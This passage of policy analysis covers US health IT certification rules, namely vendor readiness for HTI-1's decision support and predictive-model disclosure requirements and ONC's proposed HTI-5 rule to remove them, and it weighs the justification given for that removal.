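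Drummond Group's *DSI HTI-1 Market Survey Report* (2024) found that in August 2024, with less than five months left, only 17% of respondents felt "very confident" of meeting the deadlines and 30% had not started. Drummond suggested that one cause was confusion between "enabling" and "supplying" a DSI, although ONC had removed the "enabling" test eight months earlier. Drummond certifies health software and recommended that developers get expert help, so it had some interest in finding them unprepared. Vendors that felt unsure in August may also still have complied by December. The EHR Association said in Electronic Health Reporter that ONC had narrowed the scope but that many of the timelines were still too short.

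The requirements took effect at the start of 2025 (Healthcare Dive), and ONC proposed removing them that December. HTI-5, the proposed rule, aims to cut developers' costs by deleting 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria and revising seven (MedCity News, 2025). Vendors would no longer have to supply source attributes for predictive models, including intended use, known risks, training data and external validation (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). The rule would also remove the risk management requirements (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*).

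In 2023 the EHR Association said it supported HTI-1's goals but wanted a narrower scope and more time. In its July 2025 letter, it urged the health department to eliminate "low-value or duplicative" requirements. According to Reed Smith's summary, ONC justifies HTI-5 by arguing that nobody has demonstrated the clinical utility of the disclosures and that removing them fits the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

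A lack of proof of benefit is a weak reason to drop a requirement that had been in force for less than a year, especially one that never obliged anyone to read the information. Hospitals would have needed time to use the disclosures in their purchasing decisions before researchers could look for any effect on patients. But vendors have to pay for the disclosures whether or not anyone reads them, and ONC originally relied on evidence that information was missing, which does not prove that clinicians would use it. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* advised vendors to keep the features they had already built because the proposal was not yet final.
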